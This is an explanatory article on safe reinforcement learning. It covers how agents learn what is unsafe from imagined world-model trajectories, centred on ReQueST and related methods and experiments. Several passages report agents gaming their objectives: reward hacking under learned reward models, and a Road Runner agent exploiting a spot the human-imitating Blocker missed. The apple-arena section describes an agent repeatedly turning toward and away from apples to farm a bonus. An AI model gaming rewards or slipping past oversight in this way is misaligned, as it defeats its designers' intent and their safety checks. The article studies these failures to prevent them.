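# How AI Agents Can Learn What Is Dangerous from Imagined Rather than Real Experience

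## What does it mean to learn about danger from imagined trajectories?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It works well where errors do little harm. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with more dangerous errors through the example of a program that has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to do so. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road it would destroy the car and could kill its passengers. Alternatively, the program can learn a model of how its surroundings behave, use the model to predict what would happen at the edge, and learn from that prediction.

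An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as the car's position, heading and speed, and a trajectory is a sequence of states together with the agent's actions in them. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. Training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to increase the total reward. An unsafe state is one the agent must not enter, such as the bottom of the cliff, and each real entry counts as a violation. Safe exploration means learning about an unfamiliar environment without causing harm. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give two examples of what it should prevent: driving a mobile robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss.

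A "model-free" agent learns by trial and error, using rewards without predicting what comes next. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that such an agent has no grounds for avoiding a harmful action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

### From recorded transitions to imagined trajectories

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Engineers train a neural network on a record of transitions, each of which holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The network learns to predict the reward and the next state from the current state and the action, as the training algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The agent that supplies the record need not be good at its task. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, let an agent act at random through 10,000 runs of a video game, while Rahtz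 and colleagues paid people to explore a simulated arena carefully. How the record is collected matters for safety because random behaviour produces real violations of its own.

Prediction is harder when the input comes from a camera. A colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, the size that Rahtz and colleagues used, consists of 20,736 numbers, most of which have little bearing on what happens next. Many world models therefore work with a compact state. An encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from the list, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Ha and Schmidhuber used 32 numbers per frame for a racing game and 64 for a shooting game. The model then predicts the next list from the current one, which is fast because it does not have to generate images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*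 (2020) reports 2,500 imagined trajectories in parallel on a single graphics processor.

Compression can also lose information. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder did not reliably preserve the number of monsters in the room, which did little harm in their game. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable on which a safe choice depends. For example, a compact state might drop a patch of ice that never affected the recorded rewards.

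To produce an imagined trajectory, the program starts from a real state, picks an action and feeds both into the world model, which predicts the next state. The program then feeds that prediction back in with another action, and repeats this for as many steps as it needs. The model receives no observations from the real environment after the start, so it must be trained to predict without them. In the design that *DreamTest* (2026) summarises, one part of the network infers the compact state using the current observation, and another part learns to predict that state without it. Only the predictor runs during imagination. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) gave a model of this type five images and had it predict the next 45 steps from the actions alone. Errors can accumulate because each prediction builds on the one before. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical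 AI* (2026) links this to model exploitation, in which an agent chooses actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them.

Model-predictive control (MPC) is the most direct way to turn such predictions into behaviour. The agent imagines many action sequences from its current state, adds up the predicted reward along each, carries out the first steps of the best one, and then plans again from the state it actually reaches. Rahtz and colleagues sampled 128 random sequences of 100 steps (a little under two seconds at the pace of their recordings), carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and then replanned. They discounted reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward at the end of the plan counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Replanning gives the agent regular chances to correct a bad prediction, but the agent doesn't account for dangers beyond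 the end of its current plan.

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train on the same task, typically from different random starting weights. The models make similar predictions where the training data is dense, but their predictions diverge where it is sparse because the data doesn't constrain them. Their disagreement therefore serves as a measure of uncertainty. Leike and Reddy use it to choose the imagined trajectories that would be most informative for a person to judge, and a planner can use it to avoid regions that the data barely covers. Disagreement measures uncertainty due to ignorance but not chance, since several models can agree that a coin is fair. Agreement is also weaker evidence than disagreement, because models with the same training data can make the same mistake.

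### Reward, cost and a limit on cost

Prediction alone does not make an agent careful. The agent also needs an objective in which falling off the cliff counts for something, and the usual way to write one down is the constrained Markov decision process. It gives the agent a second signal beside the reward, the cost, which marks unsafe states or actions. In the simplest case the cost is 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The task is then:

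maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. E is the average over the trajectories the policy might produce, and d is the limit on expected total cost. The agent seeks the most reward it can get from policies that stay under this limit.

An older and simpler method is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every violation and let the agent maximise the difference. Suppose a path along the cliff earns 10 points with a 10% chance of falling, and a path further inland earns 8 points with a 1% chance. With a penalty of 5 per fall, the cliff path is worth 9.5 on average and the inland path 7.95, so the agent walks along the edge. With a penalty of 50, the values are 5 and 7.5, so it goes inland. The agent switches paths at a penalty of about 22, but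 that figure changes with the number of points each path earns. Under the constrained formulation, the designer instead sets a limit d on the average number of falls per trip. If d is 0.05, the cliff path is ruled out however many points it earns. That limit still permits an average of one fall in twenty trips, and only d = 0 rules out falls altogether.

Experiments confirm the problem with penalties. Rahtz and colleagues trained a model-free agent in an arena without walls and subtracted 1 point for each fall. When they raised the penalty to 5 and 10 points, training no longer converged. In the table-tennis game Pong, Saunders and colleagues made the bottom of the screen off limits and set the penalty higher than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Violations became rare but never stopped, because the agent forgot what it had learned. As it improved, the unsafe region disappeared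 from its recent experience, and further training overwrote what it had learned there. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the experimenters froze the learning and made the agent always take its most probable action, it stopped attempting the forbidden move.

A limit on cost would not have solved this problem by itself, because a network can forget an estimate of cost as easily as an estimate of reward. The constrained formulation also does not give an agent a way to find an acceptable policy without accidents. An agent that estimates its expected cost by counting real falls has to fall to get the estimate. A world model can supply that estimate from imagined trajectories, provided that some part of the system identifies a fall as bad.

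### What happens, and what counts as unsafe

At the start, the agent does not know what happens after an action or which outcomes count as unsafe. Leike and Reddy call the case where both are missing the hardest version of the safe exploration problem. A world model supplies only predictions of what happens. It may predict accurately that a car will leave the road, drop forty metres and land upside down, yet contain nothing that marks this outcome as unsafe. In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing experiment, for instance, the world model had no access to the reward and only predicted the next frame.

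Knowledge of which outcomes are unsafe has to come from a person, a cost signal in the environment, a rule given in advance, or another model. A person is the most flexible source. Rahtz and colleagues assume only that a human can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one, so the designer does not have to define danger in code. This requires human attention, and human labels contain errors.

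A cost signal, such as a collision sensor or the "game over" flag in a video game, needs no human attention once it exists. But a model learning to predict the signal generally needs recorded cases in which the signal fired, and in the real world those cases are violations. A rule such as "stay one metre from the edge" avoids this problem, but the designer must know the hazards beforehand and express them in terms of what the agent observes, which Rahtz and colleagues consider difficult or impossible for many real tasks. Another model can judge actions quickly and without tiring, but it is only as good as the examples or rules its makers used to build it.

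The distinction helps readers assess claims about safety, because two methods can both avoid some real accidents while relying on quite different assumptions. One may learn the consequences of actions only from safe driving but still need a complete list of hazards, while another may need no list but use a world model that its designers trained on hundreds of crashes.

### Three uses of imagination

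Researchers use imagined trajectories in three ways. The first is to show them to a person, who can label a fall as unsafe before any real fall happens, as in ReQueST, the method that Leike and Reddy present. The second is to train a policy on them, so the agent practises inside the world model and learns from imagined violations much as it would from real ones. The third is to check an action before the agent takes it, by predicting where it leads and choosing something else if the prediction is bad. A safety filter does this as a separate component that replaces unsafe proposals. Model predictive control (MPC) does it as part of planning, if the planner takes predicted danger into account.

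The uses differ in when an error in the world model causes harm. An agent that checks its actions uses the model while it operates, so a wrong prediction can immediately lead to a wrong action. A policy that has finished practising may never use the model again, but as Wang and colleagues note, it can retain biases from imagined experience. When people judge imagined behaviour, they may see the wrong scenes if the model is flawed, and their answers will then teach the agent little about the dangers it will actually meet. Many systems combine two of the uses. ReQueST, for example, first collects judgements and then deploys an agent that plans with MPC.

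### From Dyna to Dreamer

The idea of learning from imagined experience long predates its use in safety. In 1990 Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, a family of programs that alternate between acting in the world and acting in a learned model of it. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes each step as a real or hypothetical experience in which the program takes an action in some state, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The program then moves its estimate of the old state's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the new state. It makes this update in the same way for both kinds of experience, but also uses real experience to improve the world model.

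Sutton tested this in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid and varied the number of hypothetical steps per real step. Without hypothetical steps, the program needed many trips to find a short route, because each trip taught it only one more step of the way. With 100 per real step, it generally found and followed the best path by its fourth trip from start to goal.

Dyna reduced the need for real experience, but the way it handled untried actions would be dangerous near a cliff. In experiments with one version, Dyna-Q, Sutton had the model assume that an action the program had never tried would earn nothing and leave the state unchanged. A variant added a bonus for actions that the program had not tried for a long time. This bonus encourages useful exploration in a maze, but at the edge of a cliff it would reward the agent for stepping off, which the model would predict to be harmless.

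Ha and Schmidhuber applied the idea to images and neural networks, and trained an early example of an agent that learned about danger from imagined deaths. In their shooting game, the player must dodge fireballs and survive for as long as possible. Their world model predicted the next compact state and whether the agent would die in the next frame. They trained a small controller of 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, then tested it in the real game. It survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, with a standard deviation of more than 500. Random play lasted about 210 steps, and 750 counts as solving the task. The method still depended on real deaths, because the model had learned to predict death from 10,000 random runs of the real game.

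Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues introduced the following year, turned the one-off procedure into a cycle. The agent improves its world model using recorded experience, trains its policy on imagined trajectories that start from recorded states, acts in the environment with the new policy, and adds the results to the record. A second network estimates the reward after each imagined trajectory ends, so the agent can take later rewards into account even though the trajectories are short. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best model-free agent in the comparison reached 786 after 100 million.

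In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the agent Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded experience and imagination, without interacting with the game during training. Taking fewer real steps usually means fewer chances for a real accident. But these experiments measured scores and efficiency, and were not designed to count or limit safety violations.

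### The main alternative: a person who blocks unsafe actions

A more obvious way to prevent accidents during training is to have someone watch and intervene, as a driving instructor does. Saunders and colleagues applied this to reinforcement learning. A person observes each state and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The system records every decision to train a "Blocker", a classifier that imitates the person and eventually takes over.

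The experimenters oversaw agents in three Atari games for about four and a half hours each. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents then learned to play well without any violations. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in that game after 16 million frames, when the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where it could benefit from dying and the Blocker didn't detect the danger.

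Human time limits the method. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations per attempted violation, and the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Attempts came as often as every 166 observations only because a novice agent makes mistakes constantly. As the agent's behaviour improves, a person must wait longer for each mistake to label. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a violation about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges scattered over many rooms, they estimated that the oversight would take a year or more.

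Human takeover is still used to train robots, and researchers have since learned to get more out of each intervention. But the operator generally still has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). That paper proposes handing much of this work to a second learning agent. Saunders and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2017 that an agent might instead build a good world model by exploring only safe regions, then use the model to work out which actions are catastrophic, much as chemists know to avoid certain substances to which nobody has ever been exposed. With such a model, nobody has to wait for the agent to make a mistake, because the system can generate imagined violations on demand and show them to a person, so long as the model can depict them.

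## How does a person teach an agent what is unsafe by judging imagined behaviour?

Earlier methods for learning from human feedback had people judge what an agent did in its real environment, so the agent had to reach an unsafe state before anyone could label it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) moved the judging into a world model. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), generates imagined trajectories, shows them to a person, and trains a reward model on the person's labels. The reward model predicts how good or bad a person would judge a state or action to be. Each trajectory the person judges is a query, which the conference version of the paper (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) describes as a "what if?" question. The agent starts its task in the real environment only once the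 person is satisfied with the reward model.

ReQueST assumes that the person can recognise good and unsafe states but has little time. If the program chose imagined trajectories poorly, the person might repeatedly label a car driving along an empty road, which would add almost nothing to what the reward model had learned. Much of the method is therefore a procedure for finding trajectories whose labels will change the reward model.

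### From a world model to a reward model

ReQueST starts with a generative model of trajectories. One part of it produces plausible starting states, and the other part is the world model. Together they give every trajectory τ a probability:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here s₀ is the starting state, and the product runs over all the steps. A trajectory in which a car rolls forward along a road has a high probability, while one in which the car jumps across the map between two frames has a probability close to zero. Engineers can fit both parts to recordings of random behaviour or of safe demonstrations by an expert, without reward labels.

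The program then searches for a trajectory to show the person:

maximise over τ:  J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) scores how much the reward model is likely to learn from the person's answer, and log p(τ) is higher for more realistic trajectories. The constant λ sets how much realism counts relative to J(τ). Suppose trajectory A has a J of 2 and a log-probability of −10, while trajectory B has a J of 3 and a log-probability of −30. If λ is 0, the program picks B because it is more informative. If λ is 0.1, A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the program picks A. The choice switches at a λ of 0.05.

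The program builds each query from scratch by gradient-based optimisation, rather than comparing a fixed list of candidates as this example might suggest. It holds the neural network's weights fixed and adjusts the states and actions of a trajectory in small steps that each raise the score, whereas training normally holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Because the states are adjustable, only the probability term links each state to the one before it. When λ is 0, nothing links the states, and the program can put the agent anywhere.

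The person watches the finished trajectory and labels each transition as good, unsafe or neutral. In the video game Car Racing, the player steers a car seen from above around a track. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST on this game in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. In their experiment, "good" meant reaching a new patch of road, "unsafe" meant touching the grass or the kerb, and "neutral" meant staying on road the car had already covered.

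The program adds the labels to its data and retrains an ensemble of classifiers. Each classifier takes a transition and gives a probability for each of the three labels. The reward model combines these probabilities into a single number:

R̂(s, a, s′) = (1/m) Σᵢ Σ꜀ pᵢ(c | s, a, s′) R꜀

In this formula, m is the number of classifiers, pᵢ(c | s, a, s′) is the probability that classifier i assigns to label c, and R꜀ is the fixed reward the designer assigns to that label. Suppose "good" is worth 1, "neutral" 0 and "unsafe" −10. If one classifier gives a transition a 70% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its expected reward is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. If a second classifier gives it an 80% chance of being good and no chance of being unsafe, its expected reward is 0.8. The average is 0.25, so the agent would receive a positive reward for the transition even though the average probability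 of "unsafe" is 5%. If the designer had set "unsafe" to −20, the average would be −0.25 and the agent would be penalised.

ReQueST therefore has the same weakness as the penalty method, and it has no separate limit on expected accidents. The person labels which states are unsafe, but the designer sets the constants that determine how much risk the agent will accept to make progress.

Retraining changes the reward model's predictions and therefore the score J, so the program finds new queries. The cycle of query, label and retraining continues until the person is satisfied. The agent is then deployed and plans with MPC, using R̂ as the reward.

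### Four kinds of query

ReQueST uses four versions of J, because a reward model can be wrong in different ways.

The uncertainty query looks for transitions on which the classifiers disagree. For each transition, the program averages the classifiers' predictions and measures how far each one lies from that average. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. To keep the arithmetic short, take two classifiers and only two labels, safe and unsafe. One classifier gives 0.9 to safe and 0.1 to unsafe, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 for each label, and the divergence of the first classifier from it is:

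0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The other classifier has the same divergence by symmetry, so the transition scores about 0.37. If both classifiers instead give 0.5 to each label, each matches the average and the score is zero, even though neither indicates whether the transition is safe.

The program therefore skips transitions that are only ambiguous, such as a car with two wheels on the white line, which a person may label safe one day and unsafe the next. More labels would not settle such a case. A label is more useful where the classifiers disagree, because it is likely to rule out some of the competing predictions. But the score is also zero when both classifiers give safe a probability of 0.9 and are wrong.

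The query for the highest predicted reward can find some of these shared errors. It shows the person the behaviour that the current reward model rates best, which is roughly what the agent would do if deployed now. If the person labels this behaviour as good, that is some evidence that the reward model is right. If they label it as unsafe or neutral, the label corrects a mistake that would have drawn the agent towards that behaviour.

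The program uses the lowest-reward query to look for danger. Because the "unsafe" label has the lowest value, minimising predicted reward steers the imagined agent into states that the classifiers already rate as probably unsafe. An agent earning reward in the real world steers away from such states, which is how the Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues came to forget its forbidden zone. Lowest-reward queries keep supplying examples of unsafe states throughout training, without anyone getting hurt. They also reveal false alarms when the person judges a supposedly dangerous state to be harmless.

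This search still depends on what the classifiers have already learned, and they may not predict a low reward for a hazard that resembles nothing in the labelled data. The novelty query is suited to finding such a hazard first, because it looks for trajectories unlike those the person has already judged, whatever their predicted reward.

Leike and Reddy describe what each type of query looked like in Car Racing once the reward model had finished training. When the query maximised uncertainty, the imagined car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. When it maximised reward, the car followed the road around a bend, and when it minimised reward, the car left the road as quickly as possible. A query chosen for novelty isn't necessarily dangerous, and in this example the car stood still, presumably because the earlier queries had mostly shown moving cars.

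### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks: classifying handwritten digits from MNIST (a standard set of images), navigating a flat map, and Car Racing. The digit task involves no physical hazard and mainly tests the reward learning. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which is few for methods whose results vary from run to run. The documentation of their public code, *ReQueST*, confirms that every label came from a program with access to the right answers. Unlike a person, such a program doesn't tire or misread blurry images, so these experiments test the choice of queries and the learning, but not whether people can do the labelling.

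In the navigation task, an agent must reach a goal region towards the lower left of the map and avoid a trap towards the upper right. The agent starts in the lower left corner during training, but in the upper right, near the trap, during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods adapted from earlier work, which label real trajectories from the training environment. An agent trained with those methods soon finds the goal and stops exploring, so it never learns that the trap exists.

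While learning the reward, ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any of them. As the number of queries grew, the share of test runs that ended in the trap fell from about 90% to zero. The baseline agents ended in the trap about 75% of the time and almost never reached the goal. The ReQueST agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of runs. Since it no longer ended in the trap, the remaining runs must have ended somewhere else.

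In Car Racing, the agent has to cover as much new road as possible while keeping off the grass. The ReQueST agent's reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. An image encoder produced the compact state, and a recurrent network (a neural network that carries a memory from step to step) predicted how that state would change. The result shows that the query search can work through a learned model of images. But total reward mixes progress with mistakes, so it doesn't show how many violations the agent avoided.

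ReQueST's advantage also depended on the change of starting position. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents from the same starting states as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. This makes sense because labels for distant parts of the map don't much help an agent that never goes there, while the baselines use all their labels on states the agent will visit. ReQueST's broader coverage is worthwhile when deployment differs from training, and a developer often can't know in advance how much it will differ.

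### Reward hacking, random queries and realism

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. With a learned reward model, this often happens because the model mistakenly predicts a high reward for some behaviour. In model exploitation, by contrast, the world model is wrong about what will happen. In both cases the planner tends to find the mistake, because it searches for the actions with the highest predicted total reward.

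The navigation task shows how such a mistake arises. The baseline methods had labels from around the goal but none from the far corner, and their reward models wrongly extended the goal region into places their training data did not cover. A map of their predictions showed no penalty where the trap was. ReQueST's predictions followed the boundaries of both the goal and the trap. Its highest-reward queries help by showing the person behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours while that behaviour is still imaginary. In experiments with simulated users, Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST could correct reward hacking before they deployed the agent.

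A highest-reward query exposes a mistake only if the optimiser finds it and the person recognises the result as bad. The planner may later come across a mistake that the optimiser missed. An error in the world model can also hide a problem, for instance by showing a car that stays on the road in a bend where a real car would skid. The person would be right to label the imagined drive as safe, but the same driving would be dangerous in reality.

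Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with random trajectories from the same generative model to measure how much the choice of queries contributes. Random trajectories are just as harmless to imagine, so this comparison isolates the benefit of choosing queries. The code's documentation lists better query efficiency through active learning, where the program chooses its own training examples, as an advantage over earlier approaches. There is also modest theoretical support for active selection. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) derived an upper bound on the error of a policy that learns from recorded behaviour and human comparisons. Choosing the most uncertain pairs of recordings instead of random pairs multiplies one term of this bound by a factor of at most 1, so active selection can't make the guarantee worse, but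 the improvement may be small.

Reddy and colleagues also varied λ to see how realistic the queries should be. They found that λ traded realism against information, and that the best setting differed between tasks. With a high λ, queries stay close to recorded behaviour, which is easy for people to judge but may contain few accidents. A low λ lets the program construct rare and revealing situations, but also some that could never occur. In a task with images, a low λ might also produce frames that a person can't interpret.

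The usefulness of each of the four query types also varied with the task and the amount of data the program had already collected. A developer applying ReQueST to a new problem must therefore choose several settings without knowing which will work best. Comparing them by deploying agents is what a safe method is supposed to avoid. The developer could instead compare reward models on held-out human labels, but this takes more of the person's time.

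### Does the method really avoid real accidents?

The perfect score in the navigation task needs some qualification, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement into the program instead of learning them from experience. They also limited each query to a single step and set λ to 0, so the optimiser could place the imagined agent anywhere on the map, including inside the trap, without finding a route there. They had designed the task so that only queries unconstrained by the dynamics could reach the trap.

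The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn which states are dangerous from labels for imagined states, and that an agent can then avoid the danger on its first real encounter. But it doesn't show that a program can learn a world model without accidents, or that imagined behaviour would reach the trap if each step had to follow from the last. In a realistic setting, someone would also need to know that the upper right corner exists and what it looks like before a program could show it to anyone.

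In the image-based tests, the world model was trained on recorded behaviour that Rahtz and colleagues describe as random and potentially unsafe exploration. A car that steers at random will leave the road. These real violations happen before reward learning starts, so a count of violations "during reward learning" does not include them.

Reddy and colleagues reply that developers have to do this work only once. The world model contains no information about any particular goal, so developers can reuse it for many later tasks, each with its own reward model. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about users in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. Several people with different preferences can each teach a robot their own reward model while sharing one model of how the robot moves.

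In Car Racing, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a model-free agent directly in the game, and it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it drove well. For their world model, they recorded 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or 600,000 steps. They drove mostly safely, so the comparison with random driving is hypothetical. If a random driver spent half of those steps on the grass, the recording would contain 300,000 violations, the same number that six model-free agents would cause. The world model would then reduce total violations only from the seventh task onwards. If a careful driver spent 1% of the steps on the grass, the recording would contain 6,000 violations, and the world model would reduce the total from the first task.

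So the argument is stronger when the recordings come from careful people rather than a program acting at random. It also depends on the later tasks taking place in the same surroundings, since a new vehicle or road surface calls for new recordings. And it makes sense only if the harm from accidents can be averaged over many tasks. This is reasonable for a car driving over virtual grass, but a real car wrecked during data collection can't be used for the later tasks.

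ReQueST can avoid these accidents by using safe demonstrations. But a world model trained only on safe driving has little data on crashes, so the lowest-reward query may not show them accurately.

### How well do the queries work for others?

Independent tests have been less favourable to ReQueST than the original experiments. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) used it as a baseline on tasks in which an agent watches one demonstration of how to arrange some objects, then has to recreate the arrangement from a different starting position. A single demonstration fits many goals. If a triangle ends up beside a circle, the person may have wanted the two close together, or the triangle to the left of the circle. Netanyahu and colleagues gave ReQueST the true simulator, so errors in a world model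 could not explain its results. They also gave it the same type of reward function and the same initial demonstration as their own method.

ReQueST failed to learn a reward that generalised on the eight tasks with simulated feedback. In a ninth task, three people judged 30 queries from each method, and ReQueST again did significantly worse than the rival method. The rival method generates explicit hypotheses, such as "only the distance between these two circles matters", and constructs a query to test each one. This suited the tasks because their goals consisted of such relationships. The tasks also contained no unsafe states, so the result is little evidence of whether ReQueST can learn where a hazard lies. It does suggest that informative queries are not enough when the reward model has no good way to generalise from the answers.

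Kazantzidis and colleagues found a more practical problem, which is that the person has to wait for queries. In their tests with a real user, the computer needed about 3 minutes and 14 seconds to synthesise one 50-step query for Car Racing. The best ReQueST model used 75 such queries with 49 labels each, or 3,675 labels. The person would have spent about four hours waiting and roughly an hour and 40 minutes labelling. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but a harder task may need more optimisation steps per query.

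Their alternative was to let a person drive inside the world model for about five minutes and take the queries from those drives. By their measure of diversity, these queries scored 25.64, against 14.38 for ReQueST's. The resulting agent earned a higher reward than ReQueST's, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06), and touched the grass about as often. A person who knows the game can evidently find varied situations at least as well as the optimiser. But the person has to think of the relevant dangers, whereas an optimiser might find one that hadn't occurred to anybody.

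### Labels or comparisons?

Liu and colleagues object to the labelling itself. ReQueST needs a label for every state in a query, which they consider a much heavier burden than choosing the better of two trajectories. Their method, MoP-RL, therefore shows the person pairs of imagined trajectories. It takes them from the planner, which already generates and discards many candidates while it looks for a good plan, so the queries need no separate optimisation. The reward model learns from the choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons:

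P(person prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂))

R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. If one trajectory has a reward of 10 and the other 9, the person should choose the first about 73% of the time.

Unlike a label, however, a comparison can't show that a trajectory is unsafe. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it gives the same 73% for a pair of terrible trajectories with rewards of −100 and −101. A person comparing two crashes can say which is worse, but not that both are unacceptable. Labels for individual transitions also show where in a trajectory the danger begins, which the learning algorithm would otherwise have to infer from many comparisons. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that plain comparisons improved their agent's driving but had no obvious effect on its safety. The agent touched the grass less often when the person also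 marked which clips were unsafe.

The successors also differ in which comparisons they ask the person to make. MoP-RL chooses the pairs of trajectories that should reveal the most about the person's reward function. Pace and colleagues argue that this wastes effort, because the agent doesn't need to learn the value of behaviour it would never choose. Their method, Sim-OPRL, asks the person to compare imagined trajectories from policies that could still be the best, and each answer narrows that set of policies.

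Sim-OPRL also treats its two sources of uncertainty differently. While it chooses queries it is optimistic about reward, so it looks into behaviour that might prove excellent. But it penalises states where the recorded data leave the world model uncertain. It then selects the final policy by maximising the average over imagined trajectories of

R̂(τ) − u_R(τ) − u_T(τ)

where u_R is the uncertainty about the reward and u_T the uncertainty about what will happen. A route with a predicted reward of 10 and a combined uncertainty of 6 loses to a familiar route with a reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 1. ReQueST's formula has no such deduction. It averages the classifiers' predictions, so strong disagreement about a transition can produce the same reward as firm agreement on a middling value.

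Focusing on the best candidates saves queries if the agent will start from the situations it was trained for. In the navigation task, this focus could miss the trap, as the older methods do, because no good route from the lower left corner passes near it. The lowest-reward and novelty queries use the person's time on places where a competent agent shouldn't go, but they help when the agent unexpectedly ends up there.

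Pace and colleagues' analysis also puts a limit on what any choice of questions can achieve. Their bound adds two terms, one for errors in the reward model and one for errors in the world model. The reward term shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many answers cut it in half. The world-model term depends on how much data the developers recorded and how well that data covers the best policy's behaviour, so more answers from the person don't reduce it.

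## Does it work with real people and realistic scenes?

The first tests of ReQueST used simple two-dimensional scenes, with programs standing in for people. Rahtz and colleagues moved the method to a first-person, three-dimensional environment and hired contractors to supply all the data. The contractors explored the environment to provide recordings for training a world model, then judged the imagined behaviour that the model generated.

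### The apple arena

The agent moves around a small arena and eats apples by getting close to them. Two apples lie in the open, and a third sits behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps, about 15 seconds. The colours of the walls and floor, the agent's starting point and the positions of the two apples in the open vary between episodes.

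In the cliff-edge variant, the arena has no walls, and falling off is a violation that ends the episode. In the dangerous-blocks variant, the agent must not touch two red blocks. Both variants come in three sizes. The agent starts at the same distance from the apples in every size, but the smallest arena is the hardest because its hazards are closest to the apples.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering the agent from a keyboard, 160 hours in total. They were instructed to explore thoroughly and to eat apples only some of the time, because training a world model requires recordings from all over the arena. They produced about 15,000 trajectories with 10 million frames, which is less than 50 hours of footage at the game's speed. The work was dull, and some contractors spent whole recordings standing idle or walking in a straight line.

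To teach the reward model, a contractor watched imagined clips of 50 frames and drew a "reward sketch" for each, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every frame. On a scale from −10 to 10, the contractor drew 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple and 10 for one the agent was almost touching. The curve had to drop straight to −10 as soon as the agent came near the edge or a block. The first round produced 500 sketches in eight hours, and the second produced 200 in two hours.

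The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the second round, the program searched for actions that would lead to the highest or lowest predicted reward. Unlike in the original navigation experiment, it could change only the actions, so every frame had to follow from the world model's predictions.

The sketches reward closeness to an apple, so the best plan would be to walk up to one and stand beside it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a rule, the only part of the reward they wrote by hand. It gave a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward (on a scale from −1 to 1) reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. This rule led to some reward hacking, in which the agent collected the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, looking back and doing it again.

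### Fewer falls and fewer apples

The comparison agent was a standard model-free agent that received the true rewards for eating apples and falling. It eventually ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer violations during training, depending on the arena. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while an agent taking random actions ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

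All of ReQueST's training violations were mistakes contractors made while recording trajectories for the world model. If the standard agent fell at least 900 times and the largest reduction was twentyfold, the contractors must have fallen at least 45 times in each arena. Rahtz and colleagues say that they didn't try very hard to prevent falls, and that incentives for careful play could bring the number close to zero. That is plausible, since falling in a game has no consequences for a contractor, but they didn't test it. When they removed the recordings that contained violations and repeated the whole procedure, the deployed agent was about as safe as before.

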